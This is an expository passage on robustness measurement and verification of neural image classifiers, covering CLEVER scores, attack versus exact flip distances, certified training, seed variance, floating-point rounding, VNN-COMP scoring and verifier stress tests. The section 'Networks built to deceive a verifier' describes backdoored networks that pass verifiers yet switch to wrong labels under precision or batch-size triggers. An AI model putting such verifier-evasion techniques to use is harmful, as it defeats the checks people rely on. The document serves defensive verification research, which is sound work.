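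If L were the true maximum, m/L would be a proven lower bound on the flip distance. CLEVER estimates the maximum from samples, and if they miss a small steep region, the score comes out too high and may exceed the flip distance. The score therefore can't serve as a certificate.

Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that gradient masking causes this error. If a model first rounds every input value to one of a few levels, its gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER would then measure a slope of zero and return its maximum score, although a suitable change to the input would still flip the label. Webb and colleagues repeated the criticism and added that CLEVER scores are often higher than the size of a known successful attack.

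Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the score is a tool for designers who know how their own network works and can use BPDA to get past the rounding step. When they tried this on 100 ImageNet pictures, masking no longer raised the score. For flips to the second most likely label, the average score was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 when the model rounded colours to eight levels, and 0.115 when it compressed the picture first. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average change of 0.206 on the unmasked network.

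That answers Goodfellow's example, but only for masking that the user knows about and can replace. The score is still an estimate. Comparing it with attacks is also a weak check, because a score that is too high would go unnoticed if it were still below what the attack needed.

### Is probability the right measure?

Webb and colleagues argue that most applications can accept some risk. They give the example of a network that recognizes objects in the path of a self-driving car. It will almost certainly have counterexamples, and even if it had none, proving that would be infeasible. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the network is safe enough to use, and a failure rate helps with that decision in a way that a verifier's counterexample does not.

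*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* adds a theoretical argument. Learning to resist every allowed change can require arbitrarily many more training examples than ordinary learning, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. If a model is allowed to fail on a small share of changes, then for some classes of problems it needs no more examples than usual and loses almost no accuracy. This holds however small the share is, as long as it isn't zero. The result shows that such problems exist, but not whether recognizing photographs is one of them.

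The objection is that an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. In the linear model, the share of harmful changes is below 10⁻²⁰, but an attacker can find one with a single gradient step. Webb and colleagues accept this limit on their method. They write that the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more against an effective adversary than how common counterexamples are, and that their estimate can miss counterexamples whose total probability is below the floor. Wang and colleagues count some attackers among the cases that probability covers, but only unsophisticated ones who try random noise.

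Both sides can be right because they are considering different threats. Estimating the probability of a flip is the harder problem in practice, because the estimate is only as good as the assumed distribution. Most of these experiments use independent noise on each pixel, which is easy to sample, but fog, glare and a dirty lens alter many pixels together. In the linear model, switching from independent to joint changes was enough to raise the flip probability from less than 10⁻²⁰ to 45%.

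## How far apart are the two measurements on the same model?

We can compare the flip distance an attack finds with the exact distance when the network is small enough for a complete verifier to finish.

### Checking attacks against exact answers

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues made this comparison on an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten images, they looked for the smallest change that would produce each of the nine wrong labels. They found a first candidate with Carlini and Wagner's attack, then used a binary search with Reluplex to narrow the range of possible minimum sizes until it was less than 0.001 wide.

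Under ℓ∞, the search finished in 38 of the 90 cases, where the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On an adversarially trained copy of the network, the search finished in 81 cases, where the attack's distance averaged 0.211 and the true minimum averaged 0.193. For both networks, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum on average.

Some individual errors were much larger, and in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's answer. When the attack did poorly on an image for one wrong label, it often did poorly for others too. These errors occurred because the gradient at the original image led away from the nearest flip. A small step towards the known answer was enough to send the attack in the right direction, but random steps made little difference. Restarting from random points would therefore probably not have corrected these errors.

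The errors mattered less for comparing the two networks. Among the 35 cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the attack's average distance from 0.042 to 0.18 and the exact average from 0.039 to 0.165. Both grew slightly more than fourfold. But in seven of the 35 cases, the exact distance shrank, by an average of 12.8%.

In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) ran six attacks and random noise on each image and kept the nearest counterexample that any of the seven found. They compared its distance from the image with the exact minimum distance, using 18 small networks, nine for MNIST and nine for CIFAR-10, and about 2,250 images from each dataset. The networks had between 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, and the experiment took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

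The pool overestimated the flip distance by an average of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR-10. With faster settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, the averages were 4.65% and 2.04%, so the extra computation made little difference. The choice of attacks mattered more than their number, and dropping the noise and the single-step attack hardly changed the results.

The overestimates were also predictable. A straight line relating the pool's distances to the exact ones accounted for more than 99% of the variation, so a simple formula could correct most of the error. Marro and Lombardi suggest using attacks this way where proofs require too much computation, but make clear that the result is not a guarantee.

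### From distances to accuracies

A small error in distance can cause a small or a large error in accuracy. If an attack overestimates every flip distance by 4%, then at ε = 0.1 it misses the flips on images whose true flip distance is between about 0.096 and 0.1. The error in accuracy depends on how many images fall in that range.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured the error in accuracy directly. Their solver, which Marro and Lombardi later used, settled every image in the MNIST test set for five networks, which gives their exact robust accuracy. The four convolutional networks share one design, and each was trained for the ε in its row:

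| Network | ε | Accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| Convolutional, certified training | 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 0.1 | 90.97% | 90.26% | 84.59% |

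PGD is nearly right at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.4 it misses counterexamples for almost 10% of images. Tjeng and colleagues found that it was far more likely to miss them on images whose flip distance was close to ε, which fits the arithmetic above.

In all five rows, robust accuracy is closer to the attack's figure than to the earlier certified one. The incomplete verifiers of the time were even less accurate when they estimated distances on networks that hadn't been trained to be easy for them to verify. Under ℓ∞, the best lower bound was less than half the true minimum distance, so a network that was robust up to 0.1 could be certified only up to about 0.05.

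### What this implies for larger networks

Given these results, a varied set of strong attacks probably comes close to the true flip distance on ordinary and adversarially trained networks. But nobody can repeat the check on the largest image classifiers, and there are several reasons not to assume the percentages apply to them.

The averages cover only the cases the exact solver could finish. Marro and Lombardi had to leave out about 12% of their MNIST examples and 16% of their CIFAR-10 examples. In the 2017 experiment, Reluplex failed to finish more than half the cases on the ordinary network. If attacks do worse on the cases that are hard to solve, the average error over all cases is larger than the reported one.

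The networks were also plain, with no component that interferes with gradients. On k-winners-take-all, the defence that is designed to break gradients, a poorly suited attack overstated accuracy by about 50 percentage points. An average error of 2% on plain networks is therefore no evidence about the error on a new defence that breaks gradients.

Tjeng and colleagues provide the closest thing to a check at a larger scale. They tested a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at 8/255. Its accuracy under PGD was 23.48%, and the solver placed its robust accuracy between 22.40% and 22.71%, so the PGD figure was only about one point too high. But the network had been trained for certification and classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly, so it poorly represents the models people want to use.

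### A teacher and its student

For larger networks, the exact answer is usually infeasible to compute, and the gap between the two bounds depends heavily on how the network was trained. The two CIFAR-10 networks that Melis and colleagues trained at 8/255 are one of five teacher-student pairs. In each pair, the teacher is trained adversarially, and the student learns partly from the teacher and partly from a loss that rewards provable robustness.

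| Images and ε | Teacher, unaltered images | Teacher, under AutoAttack | Student, unaltered images | Student, under AutoAttack | Student, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.25% | 98.55% | 98.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43% | 93.83% | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% | 72.41% | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% | 41.99% | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
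| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% | 33.16% | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The table has no certified figures for the five teachers because Melis and colleagues estimated them all at roughly zero, using ten images per teacher and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The gap between the bounds for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255 is therefore about 42 percentage points, compared with less than one point for its student.

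Ten images is a small sample. If they were typical of the test set, about six would have had known counterexamples at 8/255, so even a perfect verifier could have proved only about four. The MNIST teacher at ε = 0.1 is more informative. AutoAttack fails on 98.97% of its images, so nearly all of the first ten were presumably candidates for a proof, but the verifier proved none.

The zero almost certainly reflects how much the verifier can prove in 1,000 seconds, not how fragile that teacher is. If the teacher's robust accuracy were really near zero, AutoAttack would have missed a counterexample on almost every digit. On the two MNIST networks for which Tjeng and colleagues computed exact robust accuracy at the same ε, the weaker PGD attack missed counterexamples on fewer than one in a hundred digits.

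The same reasoning suggests that the CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255 is more robust than its student, although nobody has proved it. The student's robust accuracy is at most 36.69%. The teacher could be less robust only if AutoAttack missed counterexamples on more than 5.3% of the test images, which is unlikely given AutoAttack's record on plain adversarially trained networks.

### Why verifiers stall on adversarially trained networks

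Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same design, each with 4,804 ReLUs, at ε = 0.1. The networks' accuracy under PGD attack was nearly identical, at 95.89% and 95.90%. But the solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image for the network with certified training and 136 seconds for the adversarially trained one.

Most of the difference seems to come from ReLUs that the solver cannot fix as always on or always off within the perturbation set. The certified network had about 121 of these per image, and the adversarially trained one had about 546. The solver also ruled out about three of the nine wrong labels in advance on the adversarially trained network, compared with between six and seven on the certified one. The total number of ReLUs mattered much less. A certified network ten times larger, with 48,064 ReLUs, had about 312 undecided ones and took 46 seconds.

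With a limit of 20 minutes per image, the solver could not settle some images for the adversarially trained network, so that network's robust accuracy is only known to be between 92.79% and 95.79%. The other network's robust accuracy is exactly 95.62%.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in flip distances. They used binary search, with up to an hour for each run, and recorded the gap between the largest ε with a proof of robustness and the smallest ε with a counterexample. For one convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the average gap was 0.007 after ordinary training and 0.046 after adversarial training with PGD. The second gap is almost 12/255, which is wider than the limit of 8/255 that most CIFAR-10 studies use. The 0.046 average excludes the 47% of images for which the verifier found neither a proof nor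 a counterexample at any ε.

An MNIST network trained with DiffAI, a method that builds a simple verifier's bounds into the training loss, had an average gap of 0.006 between the two measurements. The same design had an average gap of 0.037 after adversarial training and 0.012 after ordinary training.

The 2017 experiment with Reluplex is an exception, because the verifier finished more than twice as many cases on the adversarially trained network as on the ordinary one. Carlini and colleagues checked whether this was because fewer ReLUs switched on or off between the original image and the counterexample, but found no significant difference and left the result unexplained. Their network was tiny, so the later results are probably a better guide to the networks people use now.

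### How certified training narrows the gap

Ideally, training for robustness would minimize the worst loss that any allowed change can cause. That is even harder than finding a counterexample. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding parameters that make a ReLU network robust at just one input is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe to be strictly harder than NP. Practical methods therefore minimize a substitute on one side of the ideal or the other:

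loss at the attacked image ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a verifier's bounds

Adversarial training uses the left-hand side as its loss, and certified training uses the right-hand side, usually computed with interval bounds. The certified loss can fall because the network becomes more robust, or because it becomes easier to bound while staying equally robust.

The toy network with margin m(x) = 1 − max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2) illustrates the second way. Compare it with a network whose margin is

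n(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, x1).

Around (0, 0), both networks have a smallest margin of 1 − 2ε and a flip distance of 0.5. Interval bounds give a margin of 1 − 4ε for the original network and the exact value, 1 − 2ε, for the new one. At ε = 0.4, these bounds are −0.6 and 0.2, so certified training would strongly favor the new network, while adversarial training with a perfect attack would favor neither at this input.

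The new network is easy to bound because its output doesn't depend on x2. At the input (0, 1.5), the original's margin is −0.5, while the new network's is still 1. If a task requires different labels for (0, 0) and (0, 1.5), only the original can tell them apart. Something similar plausibly happens in real certified training, where a network may lose useful distinctions because they are hard to bound.

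One might expect tighter bounds to produce better networks, but the loosest bounds have worked best. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity, which make the loss easier to minimize. Networks trained purely on interval bounds still lose a lot of ordinary accuracy, so recent methods combine the two sides of the inequality. Melis and colleagues' student minimizes

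(1 − α) · (mismatch with the teacher) + α · (loss from interval bounds).

The mismatch is how far the student's probabilities on an attacked image are from the teacher's on the unaltered one. The weight α is 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but only 0.01 at 2/255. When Melis and colleagues lowered α on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the interval bounds had too little influence.

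The combination recovers some of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training on interval bounds alone gives 48.51% accuracy on unaltered images and 35.28% certified accuracy, while the student reaches 53.69% and 35.84%. But the teacher gets 73.55% of unaltered images right, so a user who wants the proofs must accept about 20 more mistakes per hundred unaltered images. This gap between teacher and student is about nine points at 2/255 and less than one point on MNIST.

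### Why the best scores cannot be subtracted

The best published results for testing and proof come from different networks, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap on either one. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest certified accuracy in Melis and colleagues' comparison is 40.39%. The top model on RobustBench had a lowest known accuracy of 73.71% in April 2026, about 33 points higher.

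The certified score belongs to SortNet, a network whose design prevents its output from changing faster than its input. SortNet classifies only 54.84% of unaltered images correctly, and its accuracy under attack can't be higher than that. The gap between its bounds is therefore at most about 14 points. The RobustBench leader was trained adversarially, and if verifiers do as badly on it as on Melis and colleagues' teachers, its gap is more than 70 points.

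The 33-point gap measures how much lower a score someone must accept to have one that is proven. It reflects the current state of the field, and better training could shrink it without any improvement in verifiers.

### Variation from one image to the next

Flip distances also vary between images, which a single accuracy figure does not show. Bosman and colleagues estimated these distances for 12 MNIST networks with ordinary training, using up to 100 training images and 100 test images for each. For 11 of the networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. In such a distribution, most images have fairly small flip distances and a few have much larger ones. The researchers found no significant difference between training and test images.

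Bosman and colleagues hope that such a regular pattern will let people estimate a network's robustness without verifying many images. The evidence is thin so far, because a statistical test on 100 images can easily miss a departure from the pattern. Most of the adversarially trained MNIST networks did not fit the pattern.

Because of the spread of distances, the ranking of two networks can also reverse when ε changes. At ε = 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. Testing at only one ε would not have shown this reversal.

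Which images are fragile also varies considerably between networks. Across pairs of networks, the rank correlation between flip distances on test images averaged 0.39, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship, and for one pair it was only 0.13. An image that is safe on one model may therefore be easy to attack on its replacement, even if the two models have similar average flip distances.

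### Variation from one training run to the next

A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting parameters. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds and ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images for each. The networks' ordinary accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points, and the highest and lowest shares were 83 points apart.

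The result is less strange given the neighbouring values of ε. The average share with a proof was 81.6% at 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008, a fall of about 30 points for every 0.001. Changing the seed would only have to shift the typical certified distance by 0.001, or a quarter of a colour step, to produce a spread of that size. Le and Cao measured only proofs, so we can't tell from their figures whether the seeds changed the flip distances or only how easy the networks were to verify.

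The variation was smaller on a second task, recognizing frost in pictures of Mars, where the standard deviation ranged from 4.9 to 11.8 points depending on ε. Le and Cao also split the 100 images into halves to see whether the seeds that did well on one half did well on the other. The correlation was always above 0.96 on MNIST but fell as low as 0.31 on the Mars pictures. Each half had only 50 images, so noise may explain part of the low correlation.

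Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and they conclude that such results are likely unconvincing. The comparison is unfair to those papers because Le and Cao's networks were trained in the ordinary way, while the papers were about methods designed to make robustness provable.

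Melis and colleagues give a better idea of how much results vary under certified training. With three seeds on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their method's certified accuracy was 35.78% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, compared with 35.05% and 0.90 points for an earlier method, MTL-IBP. This variation is much smaller than a spread of 29 points. But the new method leads by only 0.73 points, less than one standard deviation of the old one, so a milder version of Le and Cao's warning still applies. A lead of less than a point from a single training run is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

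### Do attacks and verifiers rank models in the same order?

The two measurements often don't agree, even when the models are closely related. Melis and colleagues compared three ways to train a student model from the same teacher. AD-CERT, the method described above, matches the teacher's probabilities on attacked images. RSLAD-CERT matches them on both attacked and unaltered images, and De Palma's CC-DIST matches the values inside the network just before its last layer. All three used the same design and verifier.

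| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: under AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, 2/255: certified | CIFAR-10, 8/255: under AutoAttack | CIFAR-10, 8/255: certified | TinyImageNet, 1/255: under AutoAttack | TinyImageNet, 1/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 68.38% | 65.20% | 36.46% | 35.60% | 30.68% | 27.68% |
| RSLAD-CERT | 68.27% | 64.36% | 36.50% | 35.19% | 30.90% | 27.14% |
| CC-DIST | 69.97% | 59.80% | 35.69% | 34.55% | 32.66% | 23.57% |

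On TinyImageNet, ranking the networks by accuracy under attack gives the reverse of ranking them by certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-DIST has the highest accuracy under attack, but its certified accuracy is the lowest by more than four points. Its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 59.80% to 69.97%. AD-CERT's entire range falls within that one, so we can't tell from these figures which of the two networks is more robust.

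At 8/255 the bounds are close together, and CC-DIST is last on both. But its robust accuracy could be as high as 35.69%, and AD-CERT's could be as low as 35.60%. Because these ranges overlap by 0.09 points, the order of the two models is uncertain.

One model is certainly more robust than another on a set of images when its certified accuracy is higher than the other's accuracy under attack, because its lowest possible robust accuracy is then above the other's highest. This is rare among the networks discussed here, but it happens with the MNIST pair at ε = 0.3. The student's certified accuracy on the test images is 93.98%, and the teacher's accuracy under AutoAttack is 93.83%. The student is therefore more robust than the teacher on those images, even though the verifier could prove almost nothing about the teacher.

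## What can a proof of robustness fail to guarantee?

The conclusion that the MNIST student is more robust than its teacher holds only if the student's certified accuracy is a true lower bound. A verifier proves a property of a mathematical function over a set of inputs. The program that runs may compute a slightly different function, and the inputs that matter may lie outside that set.

### How rounding changes a network

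Most networks run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. After each addition or multiplication, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store. Most verifiers analyse the network as if it used real numbers, which need no rounding.

The gaps between the numbers a computer can store get wider as the numbers get larger. Just above 1 the gap is about a ten-millionth, but near one million it is 1/16. We can use this to introduce rounding errors into the toy network, whose margin is m(x) = 1 − max(0, x1 + x2) − max(0, x1 − x2). Suppose the network adds one million to each ReLU's output and starts the final subtraction from 2,000,001 instead of 1. In exact arithmetic the millions cancel, so the flip distance is still 0.5.

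At the input (0.48, 0), both ReLUs output 0.48 and the true margin is 0.04. But the computer can't store 1,000,000.48, so it rounds it to 1,000,000.5. It then calculates 2,000,001 − 1,000,000.5 − 1,000,000.5 = 0, and the label flips. A complete verifier that reasons about real numbers would certify this network at ε = 0.48, but the certificate would be false for the running program.

The order of a calculation can also change its result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so working out 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 from left to right gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Parallel processors split long sums in different ways, so the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and even the number of images in a batch. The same network can therefore give slightly different scores for the same image on two machines.

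### False certificates for ordinary networks

Ordinary networks rarely contain such large constants, and their rounding errors are tiny, so a false certificate requires an input whose smallest margin is almost exactly zero. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) describes a way to produce such inputs. Jia and Rinard trained small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks to be robust, then attacked certificates from MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer solver. The attack had three steps.

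1. Darken a certified image until the verifier only just certifies it, so that darkening it by another ten-millionth would lose the proof.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change with the lowest margin, which is now barely above zero.
3. Nudge the pixels of that changed image at random by up to 0.0000002, and keep each nudge that lowers the margin the real program computes.

The nudges hardly affect the true margin, but they change how the sums round. Jia and Rinard tested 64 images with each of five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. They found a counterexample to the certificate in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors.

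This 26% success rate doesn't measure how often an ordinary certificate is false, because the attack used images chosen to be at the very edge of what the verifier could certify. The looser verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its looseness kept it from falsely certifying any of them.

Jia and Rinard argue that it is not enough to add such a buffer on purpose, for example by running the verifier at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because a network can magnify its rounding errors by any factor. They built a network that CROWN wrongly certified as robust. In the toy network, replacing one million with ten million would bring the margin to zero even at the unaltered input, because the computer would round 20,000,001 to 20,000,000.

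### Networks built to deceive a verifier

Magnified errors are a serious concern when the network comes from someone untrustworthy. A company might use a verifier to decide whether to accept a supplier's network, and the supplier could design the network to pass. Zombori and colleagues demonstrated such an attack in 2021 by exploiting numerical errors in a verifier's solver.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, instead exploited differences between the verifier's calculations and those of the deployed network. They added a small detector to an MNIST network. The detector computes a sum like 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216, whose result depends on the precision or order of the arithmetic, and switches the network to wrong labels under the chosen conditions. Running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, one of these networks had 98.11% accuracy when it classified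 ten images at a time and 0.11% when it classified one at a time.

They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on several such networks. A configuration passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images. All ten passed on the network that was sensitive to batch size. Six failed on a network with a rarer trigger, and all ten failed on the one with the rarest. That last trigger never fired in the eight software and hardware settings the researchers tried, so missing it may matter little in practice. But all ten also missed a backdoor that fires when the deployed network uses a different precision from the verifier, an easy condition to meet.

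Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed with one order of operations can exclude a result that the program produces with another. The bounds are reliable if the program always uses the same known order and precision, and the verifier follows both exactly. Fixing the order and precision gives up some of the freedom that makes parallel hardware fast. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantized networks, in which every value is a multiple of a fixed step. If the step is large enough, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the floating-point error.

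### Certificates that allow for rounding

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) adds an allowance for rounding to an existing kind of certificate. The original certificate works like the CLEVER score, except that L, the limit on how fast the margin can fall per unit of ℓ2 distance, is proven instead of estimated. The margin at the input must be above L·ε. Checking this takes milliseconds, but L is usually larger than necessary because it has to hold everywhere.

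Murray first tested whether this pessimism was enough to offset rounding errors, using a certifier that other researchers had formally verified and that does its own calculations in exact fractions. Murray still found false certificates on the MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A PGD search found none for ordinary test images at the usual distances.

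After Murray altered the weights, some of the certificates were false. As in the toy example, the altered MNIST network adds one million to every unit in its last hidden layer and cancels it in the next layer. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a distance of 0.3. PGD found counterexamples within that distance for 24 of the certified images. Similar changes to the other models produced false certificates for at least 2.5% of certified images on Fashion MNIST and 7.9% on CIFAR-10.

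A larger L can't solve this, because rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps L and separately calculates an allowance for how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within ε of the input. The margin must exceed L·ε plus this allowance. For the toy network with the added millions, L is 2, and each stored output can be wrong by at most 1/32, so the allowance is 1/16. The condition is 1 > 2ε + 1/16, which certifies every ε below about 0.469. The running network's label also starts to flip at that value.

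The new certifier rejected every certificate for which Murray had found a counterexample. It still takes milliseconds per image, and its allowance for rounding reduces certified accuracy only slightly on every model except the CIFAR-10 one. For that model, using measurements from a more precise 64-bit run recovered most of the lost accuracy. GPUPoly, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the same models when it worked in 32-bit arithmetic.

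The guarantee covers only networks with fully connected layers and simple activation functions such as ReLU, running on hardware that rounds each operation in the standard way. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, but the Python code that issues the certificates has no such proof.

### When a counterexample depends on the machine

Rounding can also cast doubt on a counterexample. Normally anyone can confirm one by running the model on it, but if the margin is extremely close to zero, the result may depend on the machine. This first came up at VNN-COMP in 2025, when some counterexamples that held on the hardware a tool ran on failed on the hardware used for judging.

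Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the competition twice. The first scoring accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly, and the second also accepted one that missed by up to 0.000001. These are the numbers of answers they counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
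| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they count a proof as wrong if another tool supplies an acceptable counterexample. The tolerance raised these numbers because a more lenient rule accepts more counterexamples. SobolBox lost 382 of its 1,122 accepted proofs this way. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had no errors under either rule.

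The larger figures may include correct proofs that were counted as errors. At ε = 0.4999999, the original toy network's smallest margin is 0.0000002, so the network is robust and a proof would be correct. But the input (0.4999999, 0) has a margin below 0.000001, so under the lenient rule it would be a counterexample and the correct proof would count as an error. Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance changes the problem itself, and that two contradictory answers can both be right.

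Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed limits, and the organizers run the network on it in a fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the organizers can't use it to penalize another tool's proof. Fixing the software version makes the results repeatable, though a different version might give a different answer in borderline cases.

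Verifiers still made errors under these rules. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect or unsupported answers alongside 2,637 accepted ones, and nnenum had 58 alongside 1,378. Even α,β-CROWN had one, and Agate, an early prototype, had 955. The published totals do not separate false proofs from bad counterexamples, so they give only an upper limit on how many proofs were wrong.

### Testing the verifier

A verifier is a large program, and some of its errors are ordinary bugs. They are hard to notice because a false proof looks just like a true one unless somebody finds a counterexample. One way to catch them is to test the verifier on problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark, for example, has 100 formulas, of which 50 are known to have a solution and 50 are known to have none.

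*SoundnessBench* (2024) uses networks that look more like ordinary classifiers. Its developers trained the networks to misclassify particular inputs chosen in advance while staying correct and robust on most others. The training also made these counterexamples hard for standard attacks to find. Many verifiers run an attack first, so an easily found counterexample would end the run before the verifier attempted a proof. The benchmark contains 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks, and it exposed bugs in three leading verifiers: α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

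Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build the opposite kind of problem, where the network is robust and the verifier has to prove it. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, includes several constructions. In one, the first layers turn every allowed input into the same point. For a single input x between a and b, the expression

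t + max(0, a − x) + max(0, x − b)

always equals t. Whatever network comes next therefore receives a constant and can't change its label, however large and complicated it is. Another construction calculates the exact flip distance of a small network and sets ε just below it.

The researchers ran five verifiers on 225 of these problems. Several verifiers wrongly reported that a network was not robust, for example when ε was 99.9% of the exact flip distance. The researchers attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. This kind of error could make a user reject a robust network, but it doesn't make a user trust one that isn't robust.

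They found a more dangerous error when they set ε slightly above the flip distance, so that counterexamples did exist. One popular verifier mishandled properties containing "or" and classified some of these networks as robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

The term "provably robust" is too strong for 22 of the 225 problems, which use networks built from polynomials. For these, the researchers ran a numerical search from 50 random starting points and kept the problem if the search found no point where the network's label flips. Like any failed attack, such a search can miss a flip that exists. More broadly, all of these benchmarks test the verifier, and they can reveal bugs in it but can't rule them out.

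### Proofs that another program can check

A user can have the verifier output a proof and check that proof with a much simpler program, rather than trusting the verifier. For branch and bound, the proof can list the leaves of the search tree and, for each leaf, the numbers to multiply the constraints by so that they add up to a contradiction.

For the original toy network at ε = 0.4, a counterexample in the leaf where both units are on would need 1 − 2·x1 ≤ 0, but the perturbation set requires x1 ≤ 0.4. Adding the first inequality to twice the second gives 1 ≤ 0.8, which is impossible. The proof for this leaf consists of the multipliers 1 and 2. The checker does the sum in exact fractions and confirms that the leaves together cover every case. Its result doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers or whether it rounded while finding them.

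The storage and checking time a proof needs depend mainly on the size of the search tree, because the proof must include every leaf. Checking it requires exact arithmetic, which is much slower than floating point. Murray found exact fractions prohibitively slow for larger networks, even for calculating L alone.

VNN-COMP doesn't yet require such proofs for robust instances, though its organizers called this a longer-term goal in 2025 and 2026. Even a checked proof would usually apply to the network as computed with exact real numbers. For the toy network with the added millions, a checker would accept a correct proof at ε = 0.48, but the running program would still change its label at (0.48, 0).

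### Proofs cover only the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs

Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out in 2017 that a correct proof can still cover too few inputs. Verifiers show that the label stays constant near one particular input, but nobody can list in advance every input a system will meet. The engineer first has to decide which inputs are legal, meaning those the model should classify correctly, and that set is usually far larger than any test set.

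Verifiers can cover only neighbourhoods that are small compared with the differences between real images. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le et al., 2022) reports that the verifiable neighbourhoods of the MNIST training images contain 0% of the test images. In one example, the training image closest to a test image has a counterexample at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2, so any verified neighbourhood around it must be smaller than that. The test image is more than 0.2 away and therefore falls outside.

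This matters less if the certificates come from a random sample, because certified accuracy then estimates how often a new input from the same source would have a proof. Another option is to run the verifier on each new input, which is practical if a check takes milliseconds but not if it takes minutes. Neither approach shows that the model's answer to a new input is right. If a model mistakes a 7 for a 1, a certificate may show only that it makes the same mistake for every nearby image.

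Geng and colleagues propose replacing neighbourhoods with regions based on features the network has learned. For each digit, they record which ReLUs are nearly always on and which are nearly always off across the training images. They then use a verifier to try to prove that every input with this activation pattern gets the right label. They report that a verified pattern can cover up to 84% of MNIST test images.

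If the pattern includes only the units that are in the same state for every training image of a zero, 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set follow it, but so do 20 images of other digits. Adding the units that are in the same state for at least 99% of those training images makes the pattern stricter, and only 775 of the zeros and one image of another digit follow it.

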